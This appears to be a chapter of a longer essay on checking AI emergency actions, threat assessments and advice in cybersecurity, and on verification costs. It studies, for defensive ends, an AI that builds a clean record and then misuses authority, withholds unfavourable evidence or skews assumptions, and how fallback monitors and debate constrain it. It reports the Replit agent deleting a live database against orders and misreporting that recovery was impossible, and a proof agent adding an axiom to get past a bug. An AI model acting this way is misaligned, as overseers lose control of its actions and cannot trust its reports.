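Suppose an AI recommends an emergency action during an attack. Waiting costs $50,000 an hour, and a check takes six hours and stops 90% of harmful actions. A harmful action costs $20 million. If *p* is the chance that this action is harmful, the expected costs in dollars are:

```
act at once:   p × 20,000,000
check first:   6 × 50,000 + p × 0.1 × 20,000,000
```

Acting at once is cheaper if *p* × 18,000,000 is less than 300,000, so *p* must be below about 1.7%. In general, the threshold is the cost of waiting divided by the harm that the check would prevent:

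```
threshold = (hours × cost per hour) / (share stopped × cost of harm)
```

Changing one part of the example at a time shows what matters most.

| Change | Act at once only if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| The check takes ten minutes and stops 60% of harmful actions | 0.07% |
| Waiting costs $500,000 an hour | 17% |
| Limits on the action cap the harm at $1 million | 33% |

A quick, mediocre check is almost always worth doing, even when a thorough one takes too long. Limiting the harm an action can do makes it reasonable to take it immediately on much weaker evidence that it is safe.

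The formula is only a rough guide. It leaves out the harm from rejecting a good action, and it assumes that every hour of waiting does the same damage, whereas an attack that spreads from machine to machine does more damage each hour. The hardest number to obtain is *p*.

### When someone else chooses the moment

The obvious way to estimate *p* is from the AI's record. If it has isolated 1,000 machines without doing harm, the upper bound on its rate of harmful actions is about 0.3% by the rule of three. That is well below 1.7%, so by this calculation it is better to act at once.

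However, the rule assumes that the next action resembles the previous thousand. A hostile AI could behave perfectly in 1,000 minor incidents and then misuse its authority in a major one. Until then it would have the same record as an honest AI, and 10,000 more minor incidents would not distinguish them. An outsider who had found a way to manipulate an honest AI could also wait for an important incident to use it. Even without hostility, a serious emergency differs from the routine cases that make up most of the record.

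Attackers can also create the emergency. If a company's software automatically blocks any address that attacks it, an attacker can fake traffic from a supplier's address and get the supplier blocked. A hostile AI that knows of a flaw can keep quiet until attacks begin and then offer a fix that nobody has time to test. People can also give in to social pressure. Before Jia Tan took over much of the work on xz, unfamiliar accounts complained about slow releases until the existing maintainer agreed to share control.

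Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of PHP2Shell, a pair of serious flaws in PHP, leaked in October 2026 before the agreed publication date, so PHP's developers had to rush out their release. The same thing happened in November with Java4Shell, a flaw in Java, and fixes came out the same afternoon. Leaking a flaw's details would be a good way to get around testing, though nothing suggests that anyone leaked these for that reason.

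Defenders should confirm an emergency from a source that neither the AI nor the attacker controls, such as a separate monitoring system. For example, Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted PHP2Shell attack four days before the patch. An alarm from a single source should trigger only actions that people can easily reverse.

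### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A hurried defensive update can do great damage without any attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of attack. The company put new versions of the program through staged testing and let customers stay a version or two behind. But it sent small files describing new attack techniques to all customers at once, so that protection could keep up with attackers.

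At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files, and Windows machines that received it began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so someone had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. About 99% of the affected software was running again ten days later.

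CrowdStrike published its root-cause analysis in August 2024. The files relied on a template with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. The July file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, read outside its memory and crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values. The company did not try the new file on a real machine first. It relied on the validator, on tests of the template from months earlier and on the success of earlier files.

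CrowdStrike described the file as a way to gather data on possible new attack techniques. An hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm, so by the formula above almost any check would have been worthwhile. But the company had built a fast route for urgent updates and also used it for routine ones.

CrowdStrike has since made the program check that a value exists before reading it, and its validator now catches such mismatches. It also releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them. Since April 2025 Microsoft has required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. It has also begun moving their software out of the most sensitive part of Windows, and Windows can now download a repair when a machine cannot start.

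The added check on reading values may be the most useful of these changes, because it protects against every later file. CrowdStrike could test that part of the program, or even prove it correct, before any emergency. A bad file could still block a legitimate program or miss an attack, but it could no longer crash the machine in this way.

### Approving responses in advance

Defenders can do the same with an AI's emergency actions. They decide in advance what the AI may do, test those actions in a rehearsal, and leave only a simple comparison for the emergency itself. A company might allow an AI to isolate machines under this rule:

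```
allow if  the action is "isolate one machine"
     and  the machine is not on the protected list
     and  fewer than 20 machines are isolated now
     and  the isolation ends automatically after 30 minutes
```

The network equipment enforces the rule, which the AI cannot edit. If isolating a machine costs $2,000 an hour, 20 wrong isolations of half an hour each cost $20,000. With the harm that low, the threshold for acting at once rises above 100%, so the six-hour check is never worth the $300,000 it costs. A person has to approve any renewal, or the AI could isolate the same machines again every half hour.

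The limit also restricts good actions. Ransomware can spread to hundreds of machines in minutes, and an attacker could use up the quota by setting off 20 false alarms. A company could raise the limit automatically when a second, independent system confirms the attack. This kind of limit doesn't help if the AI fails to isolate the machine that matters.

The security company Darktrace has described a real response of this kind. Its software, an older kind of AI than agents built on language models, learns how each machine normally behaves and can restrict one that departs from that pattern. In April 2025 attackers used a newly disclosed flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business platform, to break into a server at an American chemicals company. The software automatically limited the server to its normal activity for 30 minutes. Darktrace's analysts then reviewed the case and extended the restriction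 by 24 hours while the customer investigated. The account comes from the vendor, and one success doesn't show how often the software restricts a healthy machine.

Software makers can prepare responses too. The Java4Shell flaw is in a fast text-decoding routine that could write 64 bytes where it should have written at most two. Hackaday notes that anyone who cannot update yet can start Java with an option that turns this routine off. A reviewer can understand that change in a minute, and removing the option reverses it. The full fix requires replacing Java everywhere it runs, including inside every packaged application, so the option gives defenders time to test the fix properly.

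### Releasing a fix in stages

An emergency fix is harder to approve in advance because nobody knows what it will contain. Defenders can still limit the harm from a faulty one by installing it on a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to one machine in a thousand and waited 15 minutes, about 8,500 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The first group has to include every important type of machine, or a fault that affects only a missing type will appear later.

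Staging works well against accidents that show up quickly, but a hostile author can get around it by making a fix behave normally until a set date, after every machine has installed it. Staging also leaves the last group of machines exposed for longer to the attack the fix is meant to stop, though operators can use a temporary measure, such as the Java option, in the meantime.

### A simple system that takes over

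Control engineers have a related design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It lets a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify run a dangerous machine, with a backup controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A small monitor tracks the machine and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Sha compared the idea to the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controls are backed up by simpler ones based on those of the 747. The monitor that Ammann suggests for Guaranteed Safe AI works on the same principle.

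Suppose an AI defends a service that runs on 100 servers and needs at least 60 of them. The network equipment lets the AI isolate at most ten servers a minute. Once a minute, a monitor counts the servers still connected:

```
if 70 or more are connected:     the AI keeps control
if fewer than 70 are connected:  the fallback takes over
```

If the monitor counts 70 or more connected servers, at least 60 will still be connected at the next count. If it counts fewer, the fallback blocks further isolations and protects the remaining servers with a short, fixed set of firewall rules. So the AI cannot reduce the service below 60 servers, whatever its intentions. The proof covers only the counter, the rate limit and the fallback.

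A threshold of 65 would be too low. The monitor could count 65, leave the AI in control, and find only 55 servers connected a minute later. The designers have to calculate the threshold from how much damage the AI can do between two counts.

The guarantee also holds only if attackers do not disable servers themselves, and it does not cover data theft from the servers that remain. Unlike an aircraft, which usually has a state that is safe for everyone on board, a network may have no state that is safe for everyone who depends on it. For example, disconnecting a hospital's records protects the data but may endanger patients. An attacker who knows the switching point can also provoke the AI into reaching it, which leaves the service with its weaker defence.

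### Actions that nobody can undo

All these methods work best when people can reverse the action, so defenders should sort actions by how far that is possible.

| Action | How to reverse it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | The work it would have done, which in a hospital may include treatment |
| Block traffic | Delete the rule | Orders and messages that never arrived |
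| Install a fix | Restore the old version, if the machine still starts | Data that the fix damaged |
| Revoke a certificate | Usually impossible; issue a new one | Service until every user has the new one |
| Switch a machine off | Switch it on | Evidence in its memory |
| Wipe a machine | Restore a backup | Everything since the backup |
| Publish a flaw | Impossible | The secrecy that protected unpatched users |

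An action that looks cautious can be hard to reverse. For example, switching off an infected machine erases its memory, which may hold the only record of what the attacker did. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster, and warned that AI may further shorten the time they have. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadlines range from three to 60 days. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance recommends that agencies collect the evidence in memory before patching, and do both within 24 hours.

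Backups can also fail when people need them. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now delete backups, so an AI that wipes an infected machine may destroy the last copy of the data. Before an AI is allowed to wipe anything, someone should restore a backup to confirm that it works.

People should test for themselves whether an AI's action can be reversed instead of relying on what the AI reports. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. The agent was building an application, but a defensive agent with the same access could make the same two mistakes. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones so that its agent could not reach live data during development.

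Irreversible actions should need a person's approval even in an emergency. If there is no time to get approval, the AI can first take a weaker, reversible step, such as isolating a machine instead of wiping it or suspending an account instead of deleting it.

### Reviewing the action afterwards

An emergency action still needs the check that it skipped. Maintainers should run the full set of tests on a hurried patch while it is in use, and replace it if it fails. Temporary blocks should expire unless someone renews them, because an overlooked block can remain for years. Under CISA's guidance, agencies should produce a report within 72 hours that covers what they found, what they did and when.

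The reviewers need records that the AI cannot alter, including the alarm that set off the response and the state of the machine before the AI acted. They should check whether the emergency was real as well as whether the action was correct. If an AI declared 50 emergencies in a year and independent evidence confirmed only 10, it may be too sensitive, or someone may be feeding it false alarms. In either case, the company should shorten the list of actions the AI can take alone.

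## Judging threat assessments, attribution and strategic advice

After an emergency, reviewers can usually find out whether the attack was real and what losses the response caused, but advice is often hard to judge even in hindsight. Suppose an AI warns a power company that attackers will probably strike over the New Year holiday, and recommends cutting off all remote access. The company does, and nothing happens. Attackers may have given up when they couldn't get in, or nobody may have planned an attack. The company can't tell which, because it can't observe what would have happened if it had left remote access on.

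### Why advice has no short certificate

A certificate is useful only if passing a simple test guarantees that the answer is correct, and no test can do that for a threat assessment. The evidence is incomplete, so the same logs and reports fit several explanations, and one undiscovered fact could change the conclusion. Whether strategic advice was good also depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently.

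A forecast may be hard to check because the outcome comes too late to be useful or happens only once. If an AI puts the chance of a war within ten years at 30%, governments have to act long before the ten years are over. Even after ten years, neither war nor peace would prove that 30% was wrong.

### The false flag at the 2018 Winter Olympics

Attributing an attack to a culprit has all these problems, and the culprit may also have planted false evidence. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. On the tactical or technical level, investigators study how the attackers got in and what their software did. On the operational level, they combine these findings with other information, such as who had the skill and the motive. On the strategic level, leaders decide whom to hold responsible and what to say in public. Rid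 and Buchanan argue that attribution "is what states make of it". A program can check much of the technical evidence, such as whether a file contains a certain piece of code, but the strategic decision depends on politics.

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that the malware temporarily paralysed IT systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. The component that erased files contained a "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a program to record how it was built. This header was identical to one in earlier software from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. According to SecurityWeek, the header matched no other files in Kaspersky's database.

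Other analysts had found code that resembled the work of several different groups. Security researchers at Talos pointed out that such similarities are weak evidence, because attackers reuse each other's code just as other programmers do. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that the odd mixture might be a sign of a false flag (evidence planted to blame someone else).

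Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the file, found that the two were unrelated, and concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus program. As far as its researchers knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before, so the attackers must have expected someone to look for it. Investigators therefore can't assume that an obscure clue is genuine.

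Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus, but it did not identify the attacker. Kaspersky noticed that some methods resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but still called the attribution an open question. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, in a statement cited in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

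### How much a planted clue is worth

Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that group A carried out an attack. They then find a clue that appears in 80% of A's attacks and in 4% of attacks by anyone else. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

```
A attacked, and the clue appears:             0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160
someone else attacked, and the clue appears:  0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

chance that A attacked = 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.032) = 83%
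```

Now suppose that other attackers plant the clue 30% of the time. In the remaining 70% of their attacks, it still appears by coincidence 4% of the time, so it appears in 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 32.8% of their attacks overall:

```
chance that A attacked = 0.160 / (0.160 + 0.80 × 0.328) = 38%
```

A rarer clue or a second clue would normally make the case much stronger, but the table shows that neither helps much against forgers. We assume that A leaves each clue independently and that a forger who plants one clue plants both.

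| Evidence | Nobody plants clues | Others plant clues 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One clue, a coincidence in 4% of other attacks | 83% | 38% |
| One clue, a coincidence in 1 of 10,000 other attacks | Over 99.9% | 40% |
| Two clues, each a coincidence in 4% of other attacks | 99% | 35% |

A rare clue, such as the header in Olympic Destroyer, rules out coincidence but not forgery. The second clue slightly lowers the probability that A was responsible, because a forger always leaves both clues, while A leaves both only 64% of the time. A second clue that was hard to forge would help much more.

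If an AI does this analysis, a checker can confirm that the clue is in the file and the arithmetic is correct. But nobody has measured how often other attackers would plant the clue. An AI that wanted to blame A could ignore forgery and report 83%, and one that wanted to protect A could assume that others plant the clue 30% of the time and report 38%. Neither AI would have to say anything a checker could prove false. Investigators should therefore ask for the assumptions and try other values. With 10%, for example, the answer is 60%.

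### What a biased adviser can convey

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a person can learn from an adviser with its own aims. The adviser knows more than the person deciding, would prefer a different decision, and can say anything without penalty.

Suppose a threat is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a company wants its response to match the threat. Its AI adviser is always biased toward a response 10 points stronger than that. If the company believed the AI's exact numbers, the AI would add 10 to each. If the company expected this and subtracted 10, the AI would add more, and exact numbers would soon stop conveying the threat level. But the AI can still credibly report a rough range.

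| The AI's report | Actual threat | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 30 | 15 |
| "High" | 30 to 100 | 65 |

If the threat is 25, the AI wants a response of 35. Reporting "low" leads to a response of 15, which is 20 points weaker than it wants, and reporting "high" leads to a response of 65, which is 30 points stronger, so it truthfully reports "low". If the threat is 30, the AI wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so the boundary between "low" and "high" has to be at 30.

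A smaller bias allows more detail. In this example, an adviser with a bias of 5 points can credibly distinguish three ranges, and one with a bias of 1 point can distinguish seven. If the bias is 25 points or more, the adviser's reports convey no information.

A company can learn something from a moderately biased adviser, provided it knows the direction and size of the bias. When the adviser is an AI whose aims are uncertain, the company knows neither. If the AI wants the company's defences to fail, the two have no shared interest, and the company has no reason to believe anything it can't check.

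### When silence gives the adviser away

An adviser has less freedom if it must show evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with that of Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who in 1981 studied advisers that can withhold information but can't lie. In some circumstances, the listener's suspicion forces such an adviser to reveal everything.

Suppose an AI wants a company to buy a certain firewall. The company knows the AI has an independent test report that rates the firewall from one to five stars, with each rating equally likely. The AI can show the report or withhold it, but can't forge it.

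- If the AI always kept the report back, the company would expect the average, three stars. So the AI would do better to show a report with four or five.
- Silence would then mean one, two or three stars, an average of two, so the AI would also show a report with three.
- Silence would then mean one or two stars, an average of 1.5, so the AI would show a report with two.

Only a one-star report is left, and the company can work out what silence means.

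This argument fails if the company doesn't know whether a report exists. Suppose half of all firewalls are untested, and these are worth three stars on average. Of every ten firewalls, five have no report, one has a one-star report and one has a two-star report. If the AI says nothing about those seven, the company should expect each to be worth (5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7, or about 2.6 stars. That is better than one or two, so the AI gains by withholding bad reports, which the company can't tell apart from missing ones.

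*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs. A customer can check every number on the chart and still not know what other charts the salesman has. A company is in the same position with an AI that has read thousands of documents. The company can give the AI a fixed set of documents and log which ones it opens, so that someone can read any that it never mentions. But as with missing vulnerability findings, the log won't show what the AI noticed and didn't report, or what it already knew from training.

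### Breaking advice into claims

People can check much more of an assessment if the AI has to divide it into separate claims. The AI that advised the power company might give these reasons:

| Claim | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's account logged in at 3 a.m. on 12 nights | Search the logs | Whether the logins were legitimate |
| Attackers broke into that supplier last month | Open the cited report and trace where its information came from | Whether they obtained this account's password |
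| Ransomware groups prefer holidays | Count past attacks on holidays and on ordinary days | Whether the pattern applies here |
| Cutting remote access costs $40,000 a day | Ask the operations staff | The cost of a fault that nobody can repair remotely |
| There is a 40% chance of an attack within two weeks | Score it later, along with many other forecasts | Whether 40% was reasonable in this case |

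Someone should open every source the AI cites, because a source may not support the claim it is cited for, and five news articles may all repeat one blog post. An attacker, or the AI itself, could have written that post.

A conclusion can be wrong even when every claim behind it is true. For example, the supplier's engineers might work in a time zone where 3 a.m. at the power company is midday. An AI that deliberately left this out would still pass every check in the table. The company should therefore have someone else search the same logs for an innocent explanation.

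### Scoring forecasts

One outcome can't show whether a 40% forecast was reasonable, but a long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is any good. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of

```
(outcome − forecast)²
```

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

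The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an AI believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. Its expected score is

```
q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²
```

The AI can change only the last term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If its own estimate is 40% but it reports 80%, its expected score rises by 0.16.

A forecaster's score means little unless people know how hard the questions were. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record is unimpressive if every question was whether the sun would rise. Comparing forecasters fairly means giving them all the same questions.

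### How well AI systems forecast

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

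The institute acknowledges that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and that sports or climate records could settle some of the market questions. Both points are reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

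The forecasters could also see the market's estimate. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A good score on these questions can therefore depend heavily on other people's judgment, which may not be available for a secret or unusual threat.

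Live competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In a separate contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions with clear answers that arrive soon.

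Advice usually needs conditional forecasts. The power company wants to know the chance of a successful attack if it cuts remote access and the chance if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. The company can also score only one of the two forecasts, because it will either cut remote access or keep it.

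### The question that nobody scores

A good record is evidence of skill on similar questions but, as with emergency actions, only weak evidence that the AI will be honest when it matters most. Suppose an AI answers 499 questions honestly and lies on one, reporting 5% when it believes 60%. The lie adds 0.55² / 500, or about 0.0006, to its expected average Brier score, which is too little to notice in a score of 0.08. If the important question is never scored, the lie doesn't affect the score. Honest reporting is the best strategy only for an AI that cares more about its score than about the decision.

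Even an honest forecaster's skill may not carry over either. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored their forecasts on 38 short-term questions. The two groups did about equally well, so their records give no reason to prefer either extinction estimate.

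A company can ask the AI to forecast early signs that its assessment is right, then score those forecasts. If the AI warns that attackers have the supplier's passwords, for example, it could estimate the chance that someone tries an old, disabled password within three days. A series of failed predictions would weaken the AI's case before the company makes an expensive decision. But an AI that expects to be scored can choose signs that would appear even if its assessment were wrong, so someone else should choose them.

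### Having AI systems argue opposite sides

A company can have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges, a method called debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. An AI arguing against cutting remote access would have a reason to look for the time-zone explanation that the first AI left out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the idea in five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, the share fell from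 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

That result favours debate over a lone adviser, but a judge who guessed would have been right half the time. Small groups that voted after reading the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate before voting did not help. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right only 75% of the time.

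An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. The two studies differ on whether AI can replace the human judge. In the 2025 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that wants an AI judge would have to test the specific model it plans to use.

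Theorists are working on debates with stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes rules under which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If a claim is wrong, the opponent can efficiently lead the human judge to a flawed part of it. The guarantee assumes that people can judge the smallest parts correctly, and the number of human judgments can grow exponentially with the depth of the argument. The method suits a long calculation better than a guess about an enemy's intentions, because such a guess may have no parts simple enough to judge.

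*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two AI systems cooperate to find the simple, checkable points on which they disagree. For the power company, one such point might be where the supplier's engineers work, which a phone call could settle. Someone then has to check each point.

Debate also succeeds less often as the systems being overseen become stronger than the judge, according to earlier tests cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Two copies of one model may leave out the same fact in a debate, for the same reasons they can write the same bad patch.

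### More persuasive than champion debaters

A judge also has to resist arguments that sound better than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

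Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead shrank to 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. These limits cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive.

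False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. So being convinced by advice is poor evidence that it is sound. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones in conversation has to look them up, and few people will look up 37 claims.

The participants were online volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, and a security manager might be harder to persuade about their own network. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. But that fading wouldn't help a company that had already acted on bad advice.

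A company can apply these findings by accepting advice only as a short document with, say, ten sourced claims. This limits how many claims the AI can overwhelm the reader with, although the AI still chooses which ten to include. Even with short, slow messages, the AI was as persuasive as the best-prepared debaters. Someone who hasn't discussed the claims with the AI should check them.

### Plans that work if the adviser is wrong

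A company can also choose a plan that does reasonably well whether or not the advice is right. Suppose an AI says there is an 83% chance that group A, which attacks through email, is behind a recent break-in. The only other suspect is group B, which attacks through suppliers. The company expects another attack and has these options:

| Plan | Loss if A attacks | Loss if B attacks | Expected loss if A's chance is 83% | Expected loss if A's chance is 38% |
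|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect email thoroughly | $1 million | $10 million | $2.5 million | $6.6 million |
| Protect supplier access thoroughly | $10 million | $1 million | $8.5 million | $4.4 million |
| Protect both moderately | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Protecting both costs $500,000 more than concentrating on email if the AI's estimate is right, but saves $3.6 million if the AI ignored the possibility of a planted clue. Concentrating on email is the better choice only if the chance that A is responsible is above 78%, so the company needs to be confident of the AI's estimate before doing so.

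The company should draw up the table itself, because an AI could leave out a third suspect, or exaggerate the cost of a plan to get the company to reject it.

Many defensive steps work no matter who the attacker is. A company can restore its systems, close the route the attackers used and block their known methods without identifying them. Lee notes in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks* that analysts often group related attacks under an invented name, such as "Sandworm", to search for patterns. Lee treats this as separate from identifying the people or state responsible. Knowing a group's habits is often enough to defend against it.

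A government that wants to retaliate must name a culprit, and no plan works equally well if it names the wrong country. It can start with reversible steps, such as a private warning or a temporary sanction, while investigators look for evidence that would have been hard to plant. South Korea would have attacked the wrong country if it had retaliated against North Korea in February 2018 because of a matching header.

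## The cost of checking and who does it

There may be no reliable way to check strategic advice, however much effort goes into it. Proofs can reliably check software, but developers have written them for only a tiny part of the code people rely on. For decades the main obstacle was the effort of writing proofs. AI has sharply reduced that effort, so progress now depends more on the people who write specifications, review changes and install the results.

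### From 20 person-years to 102 days

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core. Its developers finished proving it correct in July 2009, and *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) gives the costs. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it took 20.5. For about 10,000 lines of code, that is nearly half a working day of proof per line. Nine of those person-years went into general tools and methods, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would need only six person-years of proof. The whole project cost $362 per line, which was cheap for such strong assurance. By the industry's rule of thumb, certifying software to a lower standard cost about $1,000 per line.

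In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report a comparable project with AI. They used Claude Code agents to verify the 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a teaching operating system. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and took 102 days, or about seven person-months if both researchers did nothing else.

The two projects are not fully comparable. The xv6 researchers had the benefit of a decade of improvements in tools. Their proof covers several processor cores running at once, which seL4's did not. Unlike a later proof by the seL4 team, however, it does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

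Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus rent for cloud machines. That leaves out their own time, and a flat subscription fee may not cover the provider's computing costs. The agents took in 174 billion tokens (word fragments), nearly all of them from text they had already processed. At an assumed 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $87,000, still far less than 20 person-years of expert work.

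Smaller jobs cost much less. In *Vero* (2026), a test in which agents build whole verified programs, the median successful run cost $42 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $43 with GPT-5.5. Unfinished runs cost $53 with either model, so if half the runs fail, each success costs about $95 including the failed run. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write a formal model of a system and search it for errors, which is weaker than a proof of the code. The median cost across 48 systems was $57.

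Once an agent has a specification, producing a proof can take little extra computation. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), where models fix real software problems, also requiring a proof raised the number of tokens by less than 6%.

### What people still have to do

The xv6 researchers typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. Most simply told an agent to finish a certain proof. The time-consuming cases were those where the researchers had not fully understood the problem themselves. The agents kept adding definitions for days without getting closer to the goal, until the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise request. One agent ran into a kernel bug that it did not recognise, so it changed the kernel and added an axiom to get past the difficulty.

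The researchers also nearly missed that one theorem was worthless. Late in the project they asked an agent whether every task was complete, expecting it to say yes. It replied that the work on power failures was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

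The final theorem about xv6 depends on about 4,600 lines of the project's own definitions and 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Reading them all carefully once would take one person more than six working weeks, assuming 100 lines an hour. People have to trust about as many lines for Signal's encryption code.

Larger programs may need disproportionately more work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* uses limited data, mostly from seL4, to estimate that the effort of proving grows with the square of the program's length:

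```
effort = 20 person-years × (lines / 10,000)²
```

The formula gives about nine person-years for xv6, so the AI project was roughly 16 times faster than predicted. The post had forecast a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years. Even at 16 times the speed, a 100,000-line program would need about 125 person-years. The formula may be too pessimistic for programs that divide cleanly into parts, and the Specula researchers found that their costs depended more on a system's complexity than on its size.

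### When the code or the prover changes

A proof also has to be updated when the code changes. The seL4 team found that small, local changes took little work. The code for a new request that programs could make to the kernel took a day to write and about a week to prove correct. But one change to how programs reply to each other affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The benefit was that the team no longer had to fix coding bugs in the verified kernel.

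The xv6 proof is more fragile because it covers the binary, where almost any edit moves instructions to new addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 updates. The median update took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two prompts from the researchers. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the specification also changed.

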